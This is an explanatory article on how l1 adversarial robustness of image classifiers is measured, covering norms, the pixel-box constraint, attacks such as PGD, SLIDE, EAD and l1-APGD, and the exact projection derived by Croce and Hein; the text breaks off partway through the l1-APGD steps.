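# Do l1 robustness results for image classifiers hold up?

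## What an l1 robustness figure measures

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier changes its label but a person would not. Researchers study these images partly because an attacker could use them against a deployed system, and partly because a deliberate search finds failures that random testing misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

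"Slightly" needs a number. A colour image in CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset behind most l1 results, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels each, which makes 3,072 pixel channels. Each channel holds a value between 0 and 1. A perturbation is therefore a list of 3,072 changes, and a norm turns the list into a single size:

- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one channel.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes.
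- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The l0 "norm" (strictly speaking it isn't one) counts the channels that changed at all, by however much. Some authors count whole pixels instead.

An l1 robustness figure is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may apply any perturbation with an l1 norm of at most ε. The number ε is the radius, or budget. On CIFAR-10, the usual radius is 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for l∞.

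### Where a budget of 12 goes

An attacker can spend the same l1 budget in very different ways. Here are four, each using exactly 12:

| Channels changed (l0) | Change to each | l1 norm | l2 norm | l∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 12 | 2.45 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| 3,072 | 0.0039 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.0039 |

The first row flips twelve channels from fully dark to fully bright or the reverse. The last row moves every channel by about one step on the 0–255 scale, which is too small for anyone to notice. An l0 limit of 24 would permit only the first two rows, while the l1 limit treats all four alike.

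A result for one norm doesn't carry over to another because none of the three sets of permitted images contains either of the others. In the table, the change in the last row is well within the usual l2 and l∞ limits, while the change in the first row exceeds both by a wide margin. A change of 8/255 to every channel satisfies the l∞ limit but has an l1 norm of about 96, eight times the l1 limit.

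Attacks under an l1 limit nevertheless tend towards the top of the table, and a short calculation shows why. Attacks work by raising the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. For small changes the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to channel $i$ and $w_i$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss responds to that channel. Each unit of change to channel $i$ can therefore raise the loss by $|w_i|$. An l1 limit caps the total change across channels, so on this approximation the attacker should put all of it into the channel with the largest $|w_i|$. Under an l∞ limit, changing one channel doesn't reduce how far the others can change, so the best step moves all of them by the full ε. Under an l2 limit, the best step moves each channel in proportion to its gradient.

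But no channel can change by 12. Pixel values have to stay in the box $[0,1]^d$ (with d = 3,072 here), so a single channel can change by 1 at the very most. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, built their criticism of earlier l1 attacks on this fact. The images that an attacker may really use are those in the intersection

$$S = \{z : \|z-x\|_1 \le \varepsilon\} \cap [0,1]^d ,$$

where $x$ is the original image. The best step within $S$ works through a queue. The attacker ranks the channels by $|w_i|$, pushes the first one as far as it will go towards 0 or 1, then the second, and carries on until the budget runs out. If pixel values are uniformly random, the average channel has room for a change of one half, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 channels. Croce and Hein calculated an expected 24.67.

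The box also applies to the other norms, but it matters much less there. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, it only affects channels within 8/255 of black or white. At an l2 radius of 0.5, no channel can move by more than 0.5. The corners of the l1 ball are the points where a single channel changes by the full radius, so at radius 12 every corner lies at least 11 units outside the box. An attack that chooses its direction from the ball alone therefore moves toward points that aren't valid images.

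l1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, but they can often succeed without them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one channel. They ran three l1 attacks on ordinarily trained classifiers, with budgets of 4 on CIFAR images and 20 on the larger ImageNet images. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success under caps of 32/255 or tighter. Undefended classifiers seem to be weak in so many directions that an attacker doesn't need the most efficient one.

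Results varied more among classifiers trained to resist attacks. Attacks capped at 32/255 still fooled a model trained against l1 attacks on nearly as many images as uncapped attacks did. But on two models trained against l∞ attacks, Shirian and colleagues found that one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap they tried, even the loosest, 64/255. People quote l1 figures only for robust models, so the large changes can matter a good deal to those figures.

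### A number that can only be too high

Write $f(z)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $z$, and $y_i$ for the correct label of test image $x_i$. The true robust accuracy on $n$ test images is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(z) = y_i \ \text{ for every } z \in S(x_i) \,\}.$$

An image that the classifier gets wrong without any alteration counts as a failure, because $S(x_i)$ includes the original image. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed accuracy on clean images.

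$S(x_i)$ contains far too many images to check every one, and Carlini and colleagues describe the exact quantity as computable in theory but usually intractable in practice. So researchers run an attack, which searches $S(x_i)$ and returns the best candidate it finds. The published figure is the share of images for which the attack found nothing that fools the classifier.

If an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can verify it by checking that the changes add up to at most 12 and that all values lie between 0 and 1, and then running the classifier. The image counts as not robust, and no later experiment can change that. If the attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the attack was too weak to find one, and the result alone doesn't show which. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on $R(\varepsilon)$. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is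 the subject of separate work on certified robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) likewise argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because one working attack is enough to break the defence.

Attacks run on the same classifier and images at the same radius are unusually easy to compare, because each gives an upper bound on robust accuracy for those images. Suppose attack A leaves a classifier with 54% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, and attack B leaves it with 50%. B must have broken at least 40 images that A failed to break. The true value on those images is at most 50%, so A's figure is too high by at least four percentage points, and no significance test is needed to show this. Statistics are needed only to generalise. As an estimate for images outside the sample, a figure near 50% from 1,000 images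 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On other models the ranking may flip, and Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest everywhere.

Running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each image gives a bound at least as tight as any single attack does, because an image counts against the classifier if any attack succeeds on it. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein ran four attacks at ε = 12 on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against l2 perturbations. The classifier's accuracy was 34.7%, 34.5%, 42.4% and 56.8% under the individual attacks, and 31.0% under all four combined.

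Even a standard attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), which comes from outside l1 research, reports a gap of more than 22 points between two attacks on one classifier of handwritten digits. The weaker attack was a version of PGD, the field's standard method.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check for weak attacks, which is to alter a defence so that it certainly has adversarial examples and then run the original attack on the altered version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the original defence is not evidence of robustness. Passing the test does not prove anything about $R(\varepsilon)$.

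### How the search works

A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. A black-box attack submits altered images, often several thousand per original, and keeps the alterations that bring the model closer to a wrong answer. Evaluations of defences normally assume a white-box attacker, following the security principle that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

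The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. From a current image $x^{(k)}$ it computes

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \, s(\nabla L(x^{(k)}))\right).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, $s$ turns it into a direction suited to the norm (for l∞, the signs of its entries), and $\eta$ is the step size. The step usually lands outside the permitted set $S$, so the projection $P_S$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. For l1 with the box, this projection takes some care to compute, and the early l1 attacks only approximated it. PGD repeats the cycle, typically for ten to a few hundred steps. Because a single run can get stuck, evaluators often add restarts, which are further runs from random starting points inside $S$, and the attack succeeds if any run does.

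Researchers once had good reason to trust PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, under an l∞ limit, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do significantly better, but wrote that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

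Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of the PGD attack to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. The problem with cross-entropy is easy to reproduce. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no decision, but it pushes the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen label to almost exactly 1. The gradient of the loss then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD made little progress against it. Dividing the scores by a constant, which also changes no decision, let the same attack produce a much more accurate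 estimate of the defence's robustness.

That is a case of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist. Masking can come from rounding, from randomness inside the model, or from training itself. One sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has the gradients as well as everything the black-box attacker has. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs. These can reveal masking, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that some masked models show none of them, so passing the checklist doesn't rule out masking.

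### Defences that looked strong

The defence with the best record is adversarial training. At each training step an attack, usually a short run of PGD, alters the training images to raise the loss, and the model then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe this as choosing the model's parameters to minimise the maximum loss that an attacker can cause. In practice, training approximates that maximum with a weak or predictable attack, and the model may learn to resist only that attack. In the extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting, the model resists the attack used in training but almost no stronger one, so testing with only the training attack will not reveal the problem. Researchers first described catastrophic overfitting for l∞ training with a single gradient step, where robustness against PGD collapsed abruptly partway through training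 while accuracy against the one-step attack stayed high. Croce and Hein later saw it in l1 training with a ten-step attack.

New attacks have overturned robustness claims in the l∞ and l2 literature several times. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set. Four of the seven ended at 0% accuracy, although that figure excludes the adversarial training that some of these papers had combined with their method. Adversarial training by the method of Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new attacks did not overturn the claims made for it.

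Carlini and colleagues published evaluation guidelines in 2019, but according to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), later work found overestimated robustness in 13 defences that appeared after them. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran one fixed set of attacks, with no tuning, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The result was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models. The error also carries over to comparisons. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that earlier studies had used PGD to compare the robustness of larger and smaller networks without checking whether the attack was failing.

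All of this happened with norms for which researchers at least agreed on what PGD was, but Croce and Hein observed in 2021 that PGD had no established standard form for l1.

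## The l1 attacks used before 2021

PGD had no standard l1 form because the steepest step in an l1 ball, ignoring the limits on pixel values, changes only one channel of one pixel. A hundred such steps can change at most a hundred of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Anyone who wanted a usable l1 version therefore had to choose how many values to change per step, and this number varied between papers.

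### How many channels to move

One early approach was to change every channel at each step. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) compared its own attack with an iterative one of this kind, which divides the gradient by its l1 norm and follows it for ten steps, moving each channel in proportion to its gradient entry. The iterative attack always made an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label, but its perturbations had an average l1 norm of 17.5, compared with 6.1 for EAD. Moving every channel uses much of the l1 budget on channels that hardly affect the loss.

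Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked for a number in between. They called their attack SLIDE, for sparse l1 descent. It starts from a perturbation $r$ of zero and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current image.
2. Ignore any channel that is already at 0 or 1 and that the step would push out of the box.
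3. Among the rest, pick the channels whose $|g_i|$ lies at or above a chosen percentile, and move each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the perturbation back onto the l1 ball.

In symbols, with $e_i = \text{sign}(g_i)$ for the chosen channels and 0 elsewhere, the update is

$$r \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(r + \gamma\, \frac{e}{\|e\|_1}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the total length of the step and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ the projection onto the ball. When the perturbation is too large, this projection subtracts one constant from the size of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than the constant.

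The usual percentile is the 99th, which selects about 31 of 3,072 channels. Tramèr and Boneh used a radius of 2000/255 (about 7.84) and a step length of 2. Scaling the step length in proportion to a radius of 12 gives 3.06, so each selected channel changes by about 0.1 in each step.

Tramèr and Boneh tested the idea by attacking undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers for up to 1,000 steps and tracking the loss. With a suitable percentile, SLIDE far outperformed the single-channel version. It also beat an l1 attack that other researchers had recently proposed, based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, another method for optimising within a limited set. Tramèr and Boneh blamed the Frank–Wolfe attack's weakness on its step size, which shrinks so fast that the first few steps largely determine where the search ends.

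*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) kept the same scheme but drew the number of channels at random, between 5 and 20. The total step length was 1.0 at a radius of 12. The paper used 50 steps for training and 100 for testing, with ten restarts.

| Version of the l1 step | Channels moved | Change to each at ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|
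| Steepest step in the plain ball | 1 | the whole step |
| Maini and colleagues | 5 to 20, at random | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| SLIDE | about 31 | about 0.1 |
| Gradient divided by its l1 norm | all 3,072 | in proportion to the gradient |

Tramèr and Boneh found that a model trained against SLIDE with a fixed percentile overfitted and gained no general robustness. During training they therefore drew the percentile at random between 80% and 99.5%, or about 614 to 15 channels on CIFAR-10, and doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20. Maini and colleagues also reported that varying the number of channels reduced gradient masking.

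Both groups chose their numbers for efficiency and did not derive them from the geometry of the problem. Croce and Hein later calculated that the best step within the box changes about 25 channels on average, which gives the numbers some support. Both attacks also projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped to the box, an approximation that Croce and Hein showed weakens the attacks.

### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

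SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues are fixed-radius attacks. For each image, they search within a given radius ε for a perturbation that maximises the loss, then record whether it fooled the classifier. Testing another radius requires another run.

Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the nearest adversarial example to each image and report its distance. One run gives robust accuracy at every radius, because an image counts as robust at ε if the distance found for it exceeds ε. Tramèr and Boneh used such attacks this way, running them without a size limit and discarding any perturbation that fell outside the ball. A perturbation of size 12.1 therefore doesn't count as a successful attack at radius 12, even if a little more searching would have brought it under 12.

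Papers on minimum-norm attacks often report only a success rate and an average distance. A strong attack's success rate is usually 100% when distance is unlimited, and the average distance doesn't determine robust accuracy. If the distance is 13 for every image, measured robust accuracy at radius 12 is 100%. If the distance is 4 for nine images in ten and 94 for the tenth, the average is still 13, but measured robust accuracy at radius 12 is 10%.

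**EAD** is the oldest of these attacks to have seen wide use in l1 evaluations. For an original image $x$, it solves

$$\min_{z \in [0,1]^d} \; c\, f(z) + \beta \|z-x\|_1 + \|z-x\|_2^2 .$$

In the version that accepts any wrong label, $f(z)$ is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, with a default lower limit of zero. It is positive while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. The other two terms, an l1 penalty and a squared l2 penalty, keep the perturbation small. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net, which gives the attack its name. With $\beta = 0$, the problem reduces to the one in Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack.

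The l1 penalty has a kink where a channel's change is zero, and ordinary gradient methods handle it badly. Chen and colleagues first tried the optimisation technique from Carlini and Wagner's attack, but raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 left the average l1 norm on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at about 22. EAD instead takes a gradient step on the smooth terms and then shrinks the perturbation. Any channel within $\beta$ of its original value returns to that value, and every other channel moves back towards its original value by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, a channel that has moved from 0.50 to 0.54 goes back to 0.53, while one that has moved from 0.50 to 0.507 goes back to 0.50. This removes small changes, so the perturbation becomes sparse. With EAD, the same rise in $\beta$ cut the average l1 norm from 22.6 to 13.6, while the average l2 norm rose from 1.95 to 2.40.

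The constant $c$ sets the weight on fooling the classifier. If it is too small, the penalties outweigh that term and the label doesn't change. If it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. EAD chooses $c$ for each image by binary search, trying nine values with 1,000 iterations each. It keeps the successful image with either the smallest elastic-net penalty or the smallest l1 norm from the whole search. This choice affects the reported l1 norm, which on CIFAR-10 averaged 8.2 under the first rule and 6.1 under the second.

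**ALMA**, which Rony and colleagues introduced in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), does not use the outer search. It also penalises a failure to fool the classifier, but it adjusts the penalty's weight, called a multiplier, together with the perturbation in a single run. Standard augmented Lagrangian methods solve an inner problem almost completely before each update of the multiplier. Rony and colleagues found this approach uncompetitive for attacks, partly because of the computation it requires. They dropped the requirement that the inner problem converge, smoothed the multipliers with a moving average and adapted the learning rate to the distance being minimised. ALMA works for l1, l2 and several measures of visual similarity.

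**FAB**, short for fast adaptive boundary attack, is an earlier method by Croce and Hein. At each iteration it approximates the classifier by a linear function, for which the boundary between two labels is flat, and uses the nearest point on that boundary within the box to choose its next image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) argues that FAB resists gradient masking because it needs no step size and is unaffected by scaling of the classifier's scores. Scaling up the scores can defeat PGD, but it doesn't move the points where two scores are equal. FAB doesn't resist every kind of masking, however. In a later test on one classifier with badly obscured gradients, it lowered accuracy only from 79.4% to 78.9%.

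**The boundary attack** of Brendel, Bethge and colleagues, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. It then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original, using gradients to estimate where the boundary runs. Most gradient attacks instead start at or near the original and search for a way out of the region where the classifier is right. The argument for following the boundary is that gradients are most likely to be reliable near it. Brendel and colleagues tuned each competing attack's settings extensively, and their attack still beat the competitors in almost all the cases they tested.

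The attack needs a starting image. The standard way to find one is to sample random noise until the classifier errs, but this could fail and crash the attack, so Croce and Hein started it from images in CIFAR-100, a related dataset. They also found that ten restarts of 100 iterations worked much better than one run with the default 1,000. EAD and ALMA have no restart option, so a user with more time can only run them for more iterations.

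### An l0 attack in l1 evaluations

All the attacks above need gradients, so a model that masks its gradients can defeat them all. To guard against this, Tramèr and Boneh, like Maini and colleagues, added the Pointwise Attack, which needs only the label the classifier returns. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, designed it to minimise the number of changed pixels, which is an l0 goal. The reference implementation is in *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library of attacks.

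The attack adds black and white specks to the image until the classifier misclassifies it. It then goes through the altered values, restores each to its original value and keeps the restoration if the classifier is still wrong. It stops when it can't restore any more values. The attack has no parameters to tune.

The Pointwise Attack is an l0 attack, but it can test l1 robustness because a perturbation that alters 12 channels has an l1 norm of at most 12. It is useful for detecting gradient masking. On an MNIST model trained against l∞ attacks, it left only 15.0% robust accuracy, while SLIDE left 66.9%. However, it is a poor measure of l1 robustness because it doesn't search for perturbations that spread the same budget over many small changes. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against l1 attacks, it left 84.7% robust accuracy, while SLIDE left 66.6%.

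In 2021, Croce and Hein knew of only one black-box attack designed for l1, ZO-ADMM, and no l1 code was available for it. They adapted the l2 version and gave it 5,000 queries per image. It usually found an adversarial example but could not bring the perturbation's l1 norm below 12 within that limit.

### What the attacks cost

Croce and Hein timed five of these attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network. A forward pass computes the classifier's scores and a backward pass computes the gradient.

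| Attack | Type | Work per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | fixed-radius | 100 forward, 100 backward | about 25 s |
| ALMA | minimum-norm | 100 forward, 100 backward | about 25 s |
| FAB | minimum-norm | 150 forward, 100 backward | 32 s |
| EAD | minimum-norm | 9 × 100 iterations | 105 s |
| Boundary attack | minimum-norm | 110 forward, 100 backward | 149 s |

Croce and Hein caution that these run times depend on the implementation and on the classifier. The boundary attack makes only ten more forward passes than SLIDE but takes six times as long, so it presumably spends most of its time on calculations outside the network. It took 3,612 seconds, about an hour, to run 100 steps on 1,000 of the larger ImageNet images. EAD was timed with a tenth of the iterations that Chen and colleagues used.

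These differences matter most in adversarial training, which runs an attack on every training image repeatedly. Tramèr and Boneh trained their CIFAR-10 models for 80,000 steps with 128 images each, or about 10 million attacks. At the speeds in the table, those attacks would take about 14 hours with 20 steps of SLIDE, over 12 days with EAD as timed, and about four months with EAD's original 9,000 iterations. Their network was larger than a ResNet-18, so the actual times would have been longer. They call strong optimisation attacks, including EAD, "prohibitively expensive" for training, and they designed SLIDE to be fast enough for it.

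Computing time is a weaker explanation for the choice of attacks in testing, which usually involved only 1,000 images. At these speeds, EAD with all 9,000 iterations would take about 17 minutes, and Tramèr and Boneh's test of SLIDE on CIFAR-10, with 20 restarts of 100 steps, would take about eight. They ran both attacks on their four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The two gave figures within half a point of each other on three models, and EAD's figure was 1.8 points lower on the fourth. This was reasonable evidence at the time that SLIDE, the faster attack, was good enough.

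Maini and colleagues left EAD out and gave no reason. Their l1 tests consisted of their own PGD attack and two l0 attacks, the Pointwise Attack and one that adds black and white noise. Computing time may have played a part, since they ran nearly every attack with ten restarts, having found that restarts lowered measured accuracy by 5 to 10%. But they also described their tests as the attacks of Schott and colleagues plus their own PGD attacks, and Schott and colleagues had been testing l0 robustness. The omission may simply have carried over from that earlier set of attacks. It also seems likely, though neither group says so, that authors needed a fast attack for training and then used it as their main gradient-based attack for testing too.

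Croce and Hein compared the older l1 attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers at radius 12. With 100 iterations per run, SLIDE was stronger than EAD on the eight classifiers that had not been trained against l1 attacks, and EAD was stronger on the four that had. With larger budgets, SLIDE was weaker than EAD, ALMA and the boundary attack on all four l1-trained classifiers, and its robust accuracy figures were 3.2 to 6.0 points higher than those of the boundary attack.

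## How l1-APGD and l1-AutoAttack work

Every PGD iteration takes a step and then projects the result back into the permitted set. In SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues, both operations partly or wholly ignored the effect of the box. Croce and Hein derived the appropriate step and projection for the permitted set S, the intersection of the l1 ball and the box. They used these to design l1-APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its settings as it runs, and combined it with two other attacks in a fixed test called l1-AutoAttack.

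### The exact projection

A step usually ends at a point $u$ outside S. The exact projection is the point of S that lies nearest to $u$ in ordinary straight-line distance:

$$P_S(u) = \arg\min_{z} \|u-z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-x\|_1 \le \varepsilon,\; z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The paper prints "arg max" here, which is a slip, since the solution it derives is the minimiser.

Two numbers per channel are enough to solve this. Let $a_i = |u_i - x_i|$ be the size of the change at $u$. Let $\gamma_i$ be the room that the channel has in that direction, which is $1-x_i$ if the channel got brighter and $x_i$ if it got darker. The nearest point never reverses a change, so the only open question is how much of each change to keep. Call that amount $c_i$. The problem becomes

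$$\min_c \tfrac12 \sum_i (a_i - c_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i \le \varepsilon,\; 0 \le c_i \le \gamma_i .$$

The shared budget is the only thing that connects the channels. The standard way to separate them is to charge a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of budget. Each channel then has its own small problem, to minimise $\tfrac12(a_i-c_i)^2 + \lambda c_i$, and the lowest point is at $c_i = a_i - \lambda$. If that value falls outside the range from 0 to $\gamma_i$, the nearer end of the range is best. So

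$$c_i = \max\{0,\ \min\{a_i - \lambda,\ \gamma_i\}\}.$$

If the changes fit the budget after being clipped to the box, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is the value that makes the $c_i$ sum to exactly $\varepsilon$. This is Proposition 2.1 of *Mind the Box*.

As $\lambda$ rises, the sum of the $c_i$ falls piecewise linearly. The slope changes only where a channel's $c_i$ drops below its cap, at $\lambda = a_i - \gamma_i$, or reaches zero, at $\lambda = a_i$. To find $\lambda$, the algorithm sorts these $2d$ values (6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image), goes through them in increasing order until the sum drops to $\varepsilon$, and solves one linear equation on the last segment. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows like $d \log d$, the same rate as for projecting onto the $l_1$-ball alone. The paper's pseudocode sorts the values in decreasing order and adds to the count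 of channels that are changing with $\lambda$ where it should subtract, so it is better to implement the algorithm from the proof.

*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) had already derived the formula. Croce and Hein discovered this after their own paper was accepted, and they note that the earlier work gave no algorithm and no analysis of the computation required. Shirian and colleagues derived the formula again for their capped attacks, where $\gamma_i$ also can't exceed the cap, and checked numerically that a cap of 1 gives the standard projection.

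### What clipping loses

The older attacks projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped to the box. The projection uses a similar formula without the cap, $\max\{0, a_i - \lambda_1\}$, and picks $\lambda_1$ so that the changes add up to $\varepsilon$ before clipping. Some of this budget therefore goes to changes that don't fit in the box. Clipping removes the excess without redistributing it to the other channels.

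For example, a two-channel image has values $x = (0.9, 0.2)$, the budget is 0.6, and a step ends at $u = (1.9, 0.9)$. The step increases the channels by 1.0 and 0.7. They can increase by at most 0.1 and 0.8 before reaching the maximum pixel value of 1.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After the step | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Projected onto the ball (λ₁ = 0.55) | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
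| Then clipped to the box | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Exact projection (λ = 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The ball projection gives channel 1 a change of 0.45, but only 0.1 fits, so the other 0.35 is wasted. The exact projection gives channel 1 a change of 0.1 and gives channel 2 the remaining 0.5. Its result is also closer to $u$, at a distance of 0.92 compared with 1.05.

Lemma 2.1 generalises the example. Write $A(u)$ for the result of projecting and then clipping. For every $u$,

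$$\|P_S(u)-x\|_1 \ \ge\ \|A(u)-x\|_1 .$$

The proof starts from the fact that clipping only moves a channel back towards its original value, so $A(u)$ can't exceed the budget. If the exact projection uses the whole budget, $A(u)$ can't use more. If the exact projection uses less, then $\lambda = 0$ and every channel keeps as much of its change as the box allows, so $A(u)$ can't use more in this case either.

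Often, $A(u)$ uses strictly less of the budget than the exact projection does. Suppose that $u$ lies outside the ball and that its projection onto the ball lies outside the box. Then $A(u)$ uses less whenever the exact projection uses the full budget. It also uses less when the exact projection doesn't use the full budget, as long as the step moved at least one channel to a new value inside the box. The two methods sometimes agree, for example when a step pushes a single channel far past 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, in which case both return that channel at exactly 1.

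The loss generally rises with the amount of change, so the strongest candidates tend to use the whole budget. Clipping pulls the search away from them, toward images that use less of it. Those images are still allowed and may even fool the classifier.

Clipping was an understandable shortcut. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that it is exact for l∞, where each channel has its own limits and the box only tightens them. For l2, clipping always returns a permitted image but isn't exact in general. The l1 and l2 limits apply to the combined change across channels, so reducing the change in one channel should allow more in another.

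To measure how the shortcut affects l1 attacks, Croce and Hein simulated PGD steps. They drew images with uniformly random pixel values, took a step of length ε from a random point of S, and measured how far from the image the exact and clipped projections landed. When the step changed fewer than 50 channels, the clipped projection landed far inside the ball on average, while the exact one stayed on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 channels, so they concluded that it can't easily explore large parts of S. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect on SLIDE, though, because SLIDE's step is about a quarter as long, which makes its channels overshoot the box less often and by less.

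### The steepest step inside the box

The direction of the step has a similar problem. The steepest step in a plain l1 ball changes a single channel because it ignores the box. With the box included, the steepest step solves

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i w_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $w_i$ is again the gradient for channel $i$. Moving a channel against its gradient lowers the loss, so each channel should either move with its gradient or stay put. Let $\gamma_i$ now be the room in the gradient's direction.

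Suppose a step spends something on channel $j$ while channel $i$, which has a larger gradient, still has room. Shifting a small amount $t$ from $j$ to $i$ gains $t(|w_i| - |w_j|)$, which is positive, so the step wasn't the best one. The best step must therefore fill the channels in order of gradient size. With $\pi$ listing the channels from the largest $|w_i|$ to the smallest, and $k$ the smallest number of channels whose combined room is at least $\varepsilon$, Proposition 2.2 gives

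$$|\delta^*_{\pi_i}| = \begin{cases} \gamma_{\pi_i} & i < k, \\ \varepsilon - \sum_{j<k} \gamma_{\pi_j} & i = k, \\ 0 & i > k, \end{cases}$$

with each change taking the sign of its gradient.

For example, let $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2)$, with gradient $(3, 2, 1)$ and a budget of 0.6. All three channels should get brighter, and they have room to increase by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The first increases by 0.1, the second increases by the remaining 0.5, and the third stays the same. The step is $(0.1, 0.5, 0)$, and the linear approximation predicts a gain of $3 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.3$.

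The steepest step in the plain ball is $(0.6, 0, 0)$, with a predicted gain of 1.8. Only 0.1 of that step fits in the box, so the real gain is 0.3. The exact projection can't recover the lost gain, because it never changes a channel that the step didn't change. An attack that must stay in the box therefore needs a suitable step direction as well as the right projection.

The average of about 24.7 changed channels at a radius of 12, close to twice the radius, assumes uniformly random pixel values. The step needs more than $m$ channels exactly when the first $m$ have less than $\varepsilon$ of room between them, and adding up those probabilities gives the expected number:

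$$\mathbb{E}[k] = \sum_{m=0}^{d-1} P(\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_m < \varepsilon).$$

Croce and Hein also proved a simple lower bound, which is 18.5 at a radius of 12. Real images aren't uniformly random. A black channel can change by a full unit if the gradient points towards white, but not at all if it points towards black. The best number therefore varies with both the image and the gradient, and a fixed number like SLIDE's 31 can only be right on average.

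### l1-APGD step by step

l1-APGD doesn't actually take the steepest step. Changing about 25 of 3,072 channels at a time would make slow progress, and attacks usually get only around 100 iterations. Croce and Hein kept the form of SLIDE's step, in which $t$ channels each move by $\eta/t$, where $\eta$ is the total length of the step. They changed how the attack chooses $t$ and $\eta$:

1. The attack starts with $t$ equal to 20% of all channels and $\eta$ equal to the radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 12, that means 614 channels moving by about 0.02 each.
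2. At each iteration it takes the step, applies the exact projection and computes the loss. It remembers the image with the highest loss so far, $x_{\max}$.
3. Every 4% of the iterations, it counts the channels in which $x_{\max}$ differs from the original image and divides by 1.5. The result is the new $t$.
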